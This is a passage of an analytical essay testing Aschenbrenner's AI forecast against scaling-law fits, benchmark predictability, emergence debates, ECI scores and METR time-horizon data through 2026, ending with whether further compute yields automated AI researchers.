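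Each OOM therefore removes the same fraction of the remaining reducible loss. If α is 0.05, a fraction of 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, remains after one OOM, and 0.56 remains after five.

Estimates of α differ. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, put it at 0.05. Gundlach and colleagues got 0.093 for the modern Transformer that they compared with LSTMs. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted separate terms for N parameters and D tokens. People usually call their result the Chinchilla scaling law, after the model they trained to test it:

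**Loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28**

When a developer splits extra compute optimally between parameters and tokens, both terms shrink at the same rate, and α = (0.34 × 0.28) ÷ (0.34 + 0.28) ≈ 0.154.

| Fit | α | Removed by 1 OOM | Removed by 5 OOMs | Extra compute needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.05 | 11% | 44% | 1,000,000 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 0.093 | 19% | 66% | 1,700 times |
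| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.154 | 30% | 83% | 90 times |

The rows are not directly comparable because Kaplan and colleagues left out irreducible loss, so their percentages are shares of total loss, while the others are shares of reducible loss. This explains much of the gap. Under the Chinchilla formula, total loss falls from 2.60 to 2.33 between 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP. That is a 10% drop, close to the 11% in the first row. The three studies also used different text and model sizes. The largest model had about 29 million parameters in the study by Gundlach and colleagues, 1.5 billion in the one by Kaplan and colleagues, and 16 billion in the one by Hoffmann and colleagues.

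The next table applies the Chinchilla formula to increasingly large training runs. The runs in the later rows are much larger than those Hoffmann and colleagues used to fit the formula.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 0.639 | |
| 10²² | 0.449 | 0.190 |
| 10²³ | 0.315 | 0.134 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.221 | 0.094 |
| 10²⁵ | 0.155 | 0.066 |
| 10²⁶ | 0.109 | 0.046 |

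Each OOM lowers the loss by 70% as much as the one before. Aschenbrenner's forecast uses jumps of about five OOMs. On this formula, the five OOMs that end at GPT-4's compute lower the loss by 0.67, and the next five lower it by 0.11, about a sixth as much. With α at 0.093, the second reduction would be about a third of the first, and with α at 0.05, a little over half. The two jumps add equal capability only if capability is linear in the logarithm of reducible loss, which a forecaster can assume but which doesn't follow from the scaling law.

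Nobody knows precisely how much reducible loss remains. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the irreducible part at 1.69. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt that partly reconstructed their data, put it at about 1.8. The 0.11 difference is most of the reducible loss that the original formula predicts will remain at 10²⁵ FLOP. Estimates from other text datasets range from 1.68 to 2.01, though some of that variation is real because some text is harder to predict.

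### A law for one recipe

Kaplan and colleagues also calculated the amount of compute at which their law would fail. They recommended that a developer with ten times more compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times more text. If developers kept doing this, the law would eventually predict a lower loss than a model could reach with so little text. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that this would happen at about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and conjectured that Transformer language models might reach their maximum performance there.

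GPT-4 used roughly 24 times that much compute, and models have kept improving. The conjecture depended on a training recipe that developers abandoned. Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for every OOM, so text runs short much later than the earlier calculation implied. They traced part of the mistake to the learning rate, the setting that controls how much each training step changes the model. Kaplan and colleagues had used one fixed schedule for it, which made shorter training runs look worse than necessary.

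This episode gives reasons both to trust and to doubt the forecast. A predicted ceiling turned out to apply only to one way of training, which supports Aschenbrenner's confidence that labs get past obstacles. But the curve he extends is also specific to a way of training. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed a slight bend in their data, with the smallest models following a different trend from the largest, and left it for future work.

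### Ord's scaling paradox

Toby Ord thinks people have drawn the wrong lesson from these graphs. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he starts from the graph of loss against compute in the 2020 paper. The line looks steep, but the compute axis covers many OOMs and the loss axis covers about half of one. Reducing the loss from 6 to 3 takes a million times more compute. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy:

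**Compute = constant × accuracy²⁰**

Computer scientists often treat a problem as tractable if the computation it needs grows as a fixed power of its size, but that power is rarely above 3. Ord concludes that scaling laws are evidence of "poor but predictable scaling". He told 80,000 Hours that developers had halved the error once by using a million times more compute, and could perhaps halve it once more before it was "game over".

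He does not conclude that scaling was a mistake, because when the laws appeared, training runs were so cheap that a large company could afford to make them thousands of times bigger, and the possible rewards were enormous. Progress per year has been impressive because spending rose so quickly, but progress per dollar has probably been getting worse. This is a problem for a forecast that counts OOMs, because each OOM costs far more than the last, however much progress it brings.

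The arithmetic is right for the 2020 law, but the conclusion depends on the choice of scale because loss is logarithmic. A loss of 6 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 400, and a loss of 3 means about 1 in 20. Ord's single halving of the loss is therefore also a 20-fold improvement in the typical probability, and both descriptions are equally correct.

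Ord adds that the Chinchilla results make things worse, because their curve bends away from a straight line on logarithmic axes. Any graph of total loss must bend somewhat, because total loss cannot fall below its irreducible part. Subtracting that part from the fitted curve leaves a straight line with three times the slope of the 2020 law, so halving the remaining loss takes 90 times more compute instead of a million times more.

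His point about algorithms holds up better. He argues that better methods reduce the compute every run needs by some factor but don't change the exponent, so returns diminish as fast as before. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers did improve the exponent, but the later changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested barely affected it.

### Why a small fall in loss can matter

Small falls in loss could still bring large gains in ability. Most tokens are either easy to predict, like the second half of a common phrase, or impossible to know in advance, like a stranger's name. A good model already predicts the easy ones, so further improvement has to come from the tokens in between. Predicting some of those, such as the number at the end of a calculation, depends on real understanding.

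Suppose one token in a thousand is of this kind, and a better model raises the probability it gives to the correct token in those cases from 1% to 90%. The loss on each one falls by the natural logarithm of 90, or 4.5. Averaged over all the text, the loss falls by 0.0045, about a tenth of what the Chinchilla formula gives for the step from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. A model could therefore go from almost always failing at a skill to being reliable at it with very little change in its average loss.

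Kaplan and colleagues also argued that adding random characters to every document would raise the loss by a fixed amount that no model could remove, so only the distance from the new minimum would be meaningful. Near that minimum, even a slight fall in loss might be a large gain in quality. They compared loss to economic growth, a smooth total that doesn't show which inventions produced it.

This reply removes an objection but provides no evidence for equal gains. A fall of 0.0045 in loss could just as well come from a model remembering more facts, such as football results. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss would keep improving performance on useful tasks, and the only way to find out is to measure performance on those tasks.

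### From compute to test scores

On most tests, scores trace an S-shape as compute grows. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model* Training, a study from Apple, found that a short formula captures this shape:

**−ln(score) = A / C^α**

Scores on multiple-choice tests were first rescaled so that guessing counts as zero. As an invented example of how the formula behaves, suppose each order of magnitude of compute halves the left-hand side.

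| OOMs added | −ln(score) | Score | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2% | |
| 1 | 2 | 14% | 12 |
| 2 | 1 | 37% | 23 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 61% | 24 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 78% | 17 |
| 5 | 0.125 | 88% | 10 |

The third order of magnitude adds twice as many test points as the first, even though the same scaling law holds throughout. The apparent gain from the next one depends on how hard the test is for current models.

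Krajewski and colleagues ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and scored the models on twelve common benchmarks. They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and used it to predict the scores of larger ones. The average error was 2 percentage points, and the largest, on grade-school maths problems, was 5.6. Predicting scores directly from compute also worked better than the usual method of predicting loss from compute and then scores from loss, because the errors of those two stages compound. However, the largest test run used only 6.7 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit, or 0.8 OOMs more.

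OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a longer extrapolation. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI accurately predicted the model's final loss on the company's own code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. Aschenbrenner gives a figure of six OOMs for the HumanEval result, but that is the span of the whole graph, and the prediction extrapolated across three.

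OpenAI worked with the average logarithm of the pass rate. On this scale, going from one success in 1,000 attempts to one in 100 counts as much as going from one in ten to success every time, so progress is visible long before a model becomes useful. OpenAI registered its predictions before training finished, which makes them unusually strong evidence. It had to leave out the 15 hardest problems because small models solved them too rarely to estimate a pass rate. It sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and the predictions were close for all but the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

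Other work finds that performance on specific tasks is much less predictable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved along a predictable line as loss fell. On the others, results were noisy, showed no trend, rose and then fell, got worse with scale or jumped suddenly. Small differences between studies also mattered. Performance on a test of common-sense questions scaled predictably in one study and irregularly in another, although both had trained models on the same text.

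Some of these failures are milder than they sound. Performance on a task that jumps still improves with scale, and one study found no trend on a set of yes-or-no questions only because its models were too similar in loss to show one. Krajewski and colleagues also worked under easier conditions, with carefully matched models and well-established tests. But a forecast of future models must account for changing methods and unfamiliar tasks, so its conditions are closer to those in which Lourie and colleagues found irregular scaling.

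Benchmark scores are hard to predict from compute partly because they depend on the probabilities a model gives the wrong answers as well as the correct one, according to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf et al., 2024). Schaeffer and colleagues tracked individual multiple-choice questions across five model families. On a science test, the log-probability of the correct answer was strongly correlated with compute for about 90% of questions. That share fell to about 40% when they compared the correct answer only with the other options, and right-or-wrong scoring weakened the link further. For example, a model might give the correct answer a probability of 2% and the closest wrong answer 1%, and so choose correctly. A larger model might give them 10% and 15%, and so choose wrongly despite giving the correct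 answer a higher probability than the smaller model did.

Recent methods predict scores better by using more information. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network trained on records of many past training runs. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for an S-shaped formula. However, it needs the model's scores from earlier in training, so it can only forecast the end of a run that has already started. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) gives a formula that uses both training compute and the amount of relevant text in the prompt. The formula holds across three OOMs of compute.

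### Sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it. Extrapolating from the results of small models would not predict such an ability. If important abilities emerge this way, a forecaster can count orders of magnitude perfectly and still not know which abilities the next one will bring.

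Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps come from how researchers score the models. In their addition example, described in Quanta Magazine, a model that gets most digits right still fails if the whole answer has to match. If its chance of getting each digit right rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, and the digits are independent, its chance of getting a five-digit answer entirely right jumps from 3% to 17% to 59%.

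Aschenbrenner cites this paper as support, and it explains many reported jumps, but not all of them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports results on two exam-style benchmarks, one English and one Chinese, scored in three ways. Two of the scores give partial credit based on the probabilities the model assigned to each option. On all three scores, performance stayed flat until loss fell below a certain level, then began to rise.

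*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) examines models that differ only in the random numbers used in training. Their results on long sums fell into two clusters, even on a continuous measure of error. Two runs with the same compute can therefore end up with different abilities by chance. A November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that the choice of metric explains some emergence, but that researchers also see sharp changes in continuous measures and inside models during training.

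Partial credit also faces a practical objection. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that a metric has to be judged by whether it reflects mastery of the task as well as by its mathematical form. An accountant, for example, has no use for a total with four of its five digits correct. For someone who wants to know when AI systems can do a job, the all-or-nothing score may be the relevant one, and the partial-credit score is useful only if it predicts when the all-or-nothing score will rise.

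### Choosing the graph afterwards

Aschenbrenner answers all of this in a footnote: "It's usually just a matter of finding the right log-log graph." OpenAI's coding result shows that such a graph can exist and support a real prediction. But a researcher who looks for one after seeing the results can try the raw score, its logarithm or partial credit, and drop the problems that don't fit. With so many options, some graph will probably look straight even if the underlying progress is irregular. A line fitted to past models this way becomes evidence about future ones only if the researcher fixes the test and metric first and then checks a new model against them.

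Even when researchers choose a graph in advance, they can extend a trend only for tasks that models already complete occasionally, which is why OpenAI excluded its hardest problems. The tasks that current models never complete matter most to a forecast of new abilities, but they have no measurable trend to extend.

Errors in the exponent also matter more over longer extrapolations. Suppose models now score 10% on a test and the formula from Krajewski and colleagues has exactly the right form. After 0.8 OOMs, the score would be 15% if the exponent were 0.10 and 17% if it were 0.15, a difference about the size of the formula's typical error. After five OOMs, the scores would be 48% and 66%. Accurate forecasts over 0.8 OOMs therefore provide little evidence about which score to expect after five.

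In another footnote, Aschenbrenner claims a consistent trend over more than 15 OOMs of effective compute. The 2020 paper covers about eight, and he adds later growth in compute and efficiency to reach the total. But the standard estimate of efficiency comes from fitting a scaling law to past models, so those extra OOMs depend on the law and cannot also confirm it. OpenAI named its test and metric before GPT-4 was finished, but Aschenbrenner names neither for the work of an AI researcher, so he has no graph for his most important prediction.

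## What measured gains per order of magnitude show

In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that one OOM of effective compute moves a model up by about 1.2 standard deviations on the scale of human ability in a profession. If the gain per OOM is steady, it should be visible in models released since GPT-4.

### From exam percentiles to standard deviations

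A standard deviation (SD) measures how widely people's results spread around the average. If results follow a bell curve, someone 1 SD above the average beats 84% of people, and someone 2 SDs above it beats 98%. Greenblatt converted the percentiles that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reached on several exams into SDs and took the difference.

| Exam | GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5, in SDs |
|---|---|
| SAT (US college admission), reading and maths | 0.5 |
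| GRE (US graduate admission), quantitative | 1.0 |
| LSAT (US law school admission) | 1.2 |
| GRE, verbal | 1.4 |
| Advanced Placement calculus | 1.9 |

He sums this up as a gain of about 1 SD. He notes that GPT-3.5 took about a tenth as much compute as GPT-4 and cost users about a twentieth as much per token. It was therefore probably a model a tenth the size that OpenAI trained for about as long, which is a slightly wasteful use of compute. He puts the gap in effective compute at 1 to 1.5 OOMs, so the gain is 0.7 to 1.0 SDs per OOM, which is less than 1.2.

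Greenblatt's other evidence suggests a larger gain per OOM. Scores on competitive programming and a US maths competition rose by about 1 SD from o1-preview to o1, and by about 1 SD again from o1 to o3. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and Greenblatt thinks the earlier step was about as large. But he is counting the compute used for reinforcement learning. If that is 1% of a model's training compute, using ten times as much raises the total by only 9%, or 0.04 OOMs. A gain of 1 SD per OOM of reinforcement learning compute is therefore not the same as 1 SD per OOM of effective compute.

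Greenblatt also estimates gains per OOM from brain size and from Go. People whose brains are 1 SD (about 12%) larger than average score about 0.3 SDs higher on IQ tests. A tenfold increase in size would be 20 such steps, which gives 6 SDs per OOM, or about 3 if half of each OOM goes into more training data instead. He gives this comparison little weight, though it raises his estimate somewhat. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero went from roughly the level of the 1,000th-best human player to somewhat above the best between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, which suggests about 4 SDs per OOM. Greenblatt thinks the figure might be nearer 1 if the program could not search ahead while playing, and that Go programs generally crossed the human range more slowly than 4 SDs per OOM would imply.

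Greenblatt describes the error bars on the result as huge, and they make a large difference over five orders of magnitude (OOMs). GPT-4 scored in about the top 10% on the bar exam, or 1.3 standard deviations (SDs) above the average. Gaining 1.2 SDs per OOM would take it to 7.3 SDs after five OOMs, and Greenblatt thinks the human range probably ends somewhere between 7 and 9. Gaining 0.7 SDs per OOM would take it to 4.8, the level of the best person in about a million.

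Greenblatt also doubts that one scale works at every level of ability. He considers using rank instead, with each OOM improving a model's rank in a profession 20-fold, say from 2,000th best to 100th. He expects SDs to overstate progress near the top of the human range, where rank may fit better, and rank to understate progress beyond that range. So even in the best-known attempt to give the OOM a fixed value, the value probably changes as models improve. He also derives his SDs partly from exams taken by a broad population but applies them to professions such as AI research, where people differ much less on such exams.

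### GPT-4.5 as a test of pretraining

GPT-4.5 is the closest thing to a public experiment on pretraining alone. OpenAI gave it about ten times GPT-4's compute and did not train it to reason at length. It was poorly received. According to the essay *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, OpenAI's launch video showed only small improvements over GPT-4o, and GPT-4.5 did worse than o3-mini, a reasoning model that cost a fiftieth as much. Six weeks later, OpenAI announced it would withdraw the model. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models and saw this as "a big disaster".

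The essay argues that people were making the wrong comparison. GPT-4 came out soon after GPT-3.5, but two years of updates separated GPT-4 from GPT-4.5, including GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and the first reasoning models. By then, models several times smaller than GPT-4 matched or beat it.

In an Epoch AI dataset that includes GPT-3.5, that model has an ECI of 118.6, GPT-4 has 125.8 and GPT-4.5 has 137.2. GPT-4 amazed people with a gain of about 7 points over GPT-3.5, while GPT-4.5 disappointed them despite gaining about 11 over GPT-4. The intervals are wide, especially for GPT-3.5 (104 to 122), so the second gain may not really have been larger. But these figures show no sign that the tenfold increase in compute was wasted.

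Testing whether 11 points is the expected gain from ten times more compute requires models that differ only in compute. The essay uses eight text-only Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months, assuming that Meta's methods hardly changed in that time. It fits a trend between compute and benchmark scores, extends it to GPT-4.5, and finds that GPT-4.5 scores on or above the trend.

The ECI allows the same check. Meta trained every size of Llama 2 on the same amount of text, so the largest took ten times as much compute as the smallest. Epoch AI scores them at 113.6 and 98.4, a gain of 15 points for one OOM. In the Llama 3.1 family, the gain is 11 points per OOM between the small and medium models but only 5 between the medium and large ones. That could reflect diminishing returns, though the intervals for the medium and large models overlap. GPT-4.5's 11 points fall within the range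 of these gains.

However, GPT-4.5 also benefited from two years of better methods. If efficiency grew fourfold a year, as the essay assumes in a footnote, the model was 2.2 OOMs ahead of GPT-4 in effective compute rather than 1. The essay says this adjustment makes little difference to its result, but it matters a lot on the ECI. At 11 points per OOM, 2.2 OOMs should have added 24 points, about twice what GPT-4.5 gained. At 5 points per OOM, they should have added 11, almost exactly the actual gain.

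A reader of the essay added that post-training had also improved since GPT-4, and that developers may have aimed it more closely at the benchmarks, so nobody can tell how much pretraining contributed without testing the underlying base models. GPT-4.5's results therefore rule out the claim that extra pretraining had stopped helping, but they are consistent with either steady gains per OOM or gains half as large as before.

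### Better models with less compute

GPT-5 scored 150 on the ECI, 12 points above GPT-4.5, which came out five months earlier and probably used more training compute. A forecaster who counted only physical compute would have expected GPT-5 to be slightly worse. GPT-4o scored only about 129, so if Kourabi and Patel are right that OpenAI built GPT-5 on GPT-4o's base model, nearly all of the progress since GPT-4 came from post-training.

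By contrast, xAI used more compute for Grok 4 than any other developer was known to have used, yet the model scored 3 points lower than GPT-5, which came out a month later. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that xAI had "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result", since spending money is easier than finding better algorithms.

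The next table divides each model's ECI gain over GPT-4 by the increase in physical training compute.

| Model | OOMs of compute above GPT-4 | ECI gain over GPT-4 | Points per OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 0.2 | 16 | About 80 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 1.0 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok 3, February 2025 | 1.2 | 13 | 11 |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 1.4 | 21 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 1.7 | 40 | 23 |

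The gain per OOM of physical compute is not constant. The first three models came out in the same month, and the one with the least compute was the most capable. These figures do not refute Aschenbrenner's claim, which is about effective compute, but they show that it depends heavily on the efficiency term. Bringing Claude 3.7 Sonnet down to 11 points per OOM requires crediting Anthropic with 1.2 OOMs of better methods in two years, and much of that came from reasoning training, which Aschenbrenner counts separately.

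### The ECI trend and the large models of 2026

The ECI has risen much faster since reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI fitted a line to the ten non-reasoning models that set a record on release, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and it rises by 6 points a year. Its line for the thirteen reasoning models that set a record on release between September 2024 and June 2026 rises by 14 points a year.

Growth in training compute did not speed up to match. Training compute grows by 0.7 OOMs a year on Epoch AI's dashboard, so the rise from 6 to 14 points a year means that the gain per OOM of physical compute went from about 9 points to about 20. Reasoning training is the obvious explanation, although an earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the change to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model.

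The larger models that the leading labs returned to in 2026 have continued the existing trend on the public index, although some observers have credited scale with their results. Claude Fable 5, a sibling of Anthropic's large Mythos model, scored 162.5 in June, when the trend line for reasoning models was at 162.0. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 on 16 September, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. The line, fitted to models released no later than June, had reached 165.8 by then. Extending it would therefore have predicted Astra's score closely, and a training run perhaps twice the size of Grok 4's produced no visible jump.

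The index also showed no sign of the sudden improvement in OpenAI's pretraining loss after February 2026. Either that improvement does little for benchmark scores, or gains from other sources slowed at the same time.

The results are different for Anthropic's unreleased models. In November, METR used internal data to examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check these estimates properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges.

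People have read the published part of the data in two ways. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could show a single step up at Mythos with progress otherwise continuing at the old rate, as one would expect if a larger model brought a one-off gain. But he argues that the slope has become steeper once the internal models are included. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user redrew METR's chart and read the data as a substantial jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.6 times the earlier rate. This involved some guesswork, since dprkay had to infer from timing and scores which of the unnamed models belonged to the Mythos family.

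The public scores suggest that any advantage from size was brief. Fable 5 scored almost 5 points more than Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released 12 days earlier. Six weeks later, Claude Opus 5, which dprkay treats as part of the smaller family, scored within a point of Fable 5. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI attributes its model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", so it gives scale only part of the credit.

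### Whether capability rose as fast as forecast

Aschenbrenner predicted another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 by the end of 2027. A jump of that size in METR's time horizons would take models from GPT-4's 4 minutes to about 8 hours.

Public models have passed that point. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, models would have reached 8 hours around May 2026, a little over three years after GPT-4, while the first jump took four years. By this measure, capability has risen faster than Aschenbrenner forecast.

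The ECI gives a similar figure. At Epoch AI's rough rate of 5 points per doubling of time horizon, the 40 points between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra correspond to 8 doublings. The increase in time horizon from 4 minutes to 27 hours is 8.7 doublings. The agreement is reassuring, although both measures rely heavily on tasks that software can grade.

The doubling time is the more reliable part of METR's result. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran an earlier version of the analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long each task takes people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours, though even 12 hours is past the mark. METR may also have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks. This possible bias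 remains untested and could change the doubling time as well.

A more serious doubt is whether checkable tasks represent capability in general. METR also gave models tasks that call for judgement, including designing evaluations, but its staff found none of the resulting evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the institute expects of an employee.

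*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the broadest version of this criticism, using figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons extrapolated from the models' ECI scores are 33 times longer than those OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times longer than those Google observed. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations suggest. Some real assignments are impossible for any model or person to complete as stated, which lowers the observed horizons, and Anthropic's models may be further ahead. Still, a gap of more than thirtyfold is about five doublings, and if it is widening, part of the measured rise since GPT-4 is specific to benchmarks.

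The same problem affects both jumps, since METR also measured GPT-2 and GPT-4 on well-defined tasks. Capability on well-defined software tasks has risen faster than the forecast required, but no comparable measure of messier work goes back to 2019.

### Gains per OOM of effective compute

We can also use time horizons to roughly compare the gains per OOM in the two periods. The table uses the earlier estimates of effective compute, which leave out post-training. The last two rows leave out the doublings between 2 and 30 minutes, the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found.

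| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 2 seconds to 4 minutes | 4 minutes to 27 hours |
| Doublings | 6.9 | 8.7 |
| OOMs of effective compute | 5 to 6 | 2.1 to 4.8, middle estimate 3.3 |
| Doublings per OOM | 1.2 to 1.4 | 1.8 to 4.1, middle estimate 2.6 |
| Doublings outside the flat stretch | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Those doublings per OOM | 1.0 to 1.2 | 1.2 to 2.7, middle estimate 1.7 |

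Even after the correction, each OOM since GPT-4 appears to have brought a larger gain than earlier OOMs did, the opposite of what critics of scaling expected. This does not mean that compute has become more productive, because reasoning training and better agents raised the time horizon without adding to the OOM count. Counting reasoning training as 1 OOM, in line with Epoch AI's estimate, would lower the corrected middle figure from 1.7 to 1.3, close to the earlier rate. But GPT-4's chatbot training should then arguably count too, which would lower the earlier rate.

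The evidence is therefore consistent with similar gains per OOM if effective compute has grown quickly and post-training is included. It is also consistent with gains that vary by a factor of two or more, enough to change what five OOMs would bring.

### The circularity in effective compute

A faster estimate of efficiency, such as Ho's best guess of tenfold a year, would make the gains per OOM look smaller and more regular. But estimates like this come from the rise in capability itself, so a forecaster cannot use them to explain that rise.

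Suppose models built with the same recipe gain 10 ECI points per OOM of compute, and training compute grows by 0.5 OOMs a year. Compute then accounts for 5 points a year, and the forecaster attributes the rest of each year's change to efficiency, also at 10 points per OOM. Here are three hypothetical years, one fast, one slow and one very poor.

| ECI gain in the year | Explained by compute | Left over | Implied efficiency gain | Total effective compute | Points per OOM |
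|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 5 | 9 | 0.9 OOMs | 1.4 OOMs | 10 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 0.1 OOMs | 0.6 OOMs | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | −2 | −0.2 OOMs | 0.3 OOMs | 10 |

The last column is always 10. Even if progress nearly stopped, the forecaster would conclude that developers' methods had got worse and that each OOM still added 10 points. The calculation is a legitimate way to measure efficiency if gains per OOM are constant, but it can't test whether they are, because the forecaster has to assume so to do the calculation. Ho, Denain and colleagues used essentially this method to get their sixfold yearly gain from the Llama families.

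Some estimates have this problem less than others. Ho and colleagues' 2024 rate came from loss on fixed collections of text in models up to 2023, so a forecaster can test it against later time horizons, and the test could have failed. The middle column of OOMs in the time horizon table uses that rate, which makes its result informative, though it assumes the trend continued after 2023. Greenblatt's exam comparison is also fairly free of the problem, because most of the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was physical compute. His figures for the reasoning models are more affected, because he defines a tenfold gain there partly by how good the next model turned out to be.

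METR's finding about Anthropic complicates the question but doesn't resolve it. If AI systems help researchers find better methods sooner, efficiency rises, so the gain still counts as effective compute. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that some of the recent acceleration probably came from progress becoming easier, as it did when reinforcement learning began to work, and not from more research effort. A rise in the ECI looks the same in either case. The cause matters when extending the trend, because easy gains can run out, while a growing supply of AI labour might not.

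### What a clean test would need

A clean test would vary only compute. The developer would train a series of models over several OOMs with the same recipe and data mixture, without distilling any of them from a stronger model. The Llama 3.1 family covers only 1.7 OOMs, less than half the increase in physical compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Training each size more than once would show how much results vary by chance.

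Every model in the series would also need the same post-training. OpenAI could run part of this experiment with models it already has, by making two separate versions of both the GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 base models, one with its 2023 post-training and one with the newer reasoning training. Comparing the four results would show how much of the gain since GPT-4 comes from the base, how much from post-training, and whether a larger base benefits more from reasoning training. It would not fully isolate the effect of compute, because GPT-4.5's base also benefited from better data and methods.

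The researchers would have to choose the tests and scoring in advance, and include work that software cannot mark. To check the efficiency term too, they would need to train a model with an old recipe at modern scale and see whether it needs as much extra compute as the estimates imply. Nobody is likely to do this at the frontier, since Grok 4's run cost about $490 million and the old recipe would produce an obsolete model. The test would be affordable at a thousandth of that scale, but scale-dependent methods might behave differently there.

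The leading developers probably have much of the data needed to measure the gain per OOM. Before a large run, they train smaller models with the same recipe to predict its loss, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. If a developer gave every model in one of these series the same post-training and published the scores, outsiders could calculate the gain per OOM without estimating efficiency.

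## Whether a second jump would produce automated AI researchers

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues in a few sentences that growth in effective compute would lead to automated researchers. He supposes that models will make another jump as large as the one from preschooler to smart high schooler, which would likely take them past PhDs and the best experts in a field. By then, he expects, unhobbling will also have turned chatbots into agents that can work on a problem alone for weeks. He calls the combined result AGI, meaning a system that could "fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer", including his own job and his friends' jobs. He defines the term strictly because he thinks others have watered it down to mean a very good chatbot. His definition doesn't require the system to do anything else, because he expects automated researchers to solve the remaining problems.

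This inference has three premises. First, the second jump has to be as large as the first. Second, one such jump from GPT-4 has to be enough to reach a researcher's ability. Third, unhobbling has to supply agency, so that a model with a researcher's knowledge can also do a researcher's job. The earlier sections tested the first premise, and the third has held up well since 2024. The second has the least support in the essay, and counting OOMs more carefully cannot support it.

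### Where a researcher sits on the scale

Even if a forecaster in 2024 had known exactly how much effective compute the best model of December 2027 would have, they would not have known whether that model could do AI research. The points on a scale of effective compute are past models, and the only human reference points are the school ages that Aschenbrenner added by analogy. Finding out how much effective compute an automated researcher needs would require a model that already does the job, and the forecast would be unnecessary by then.

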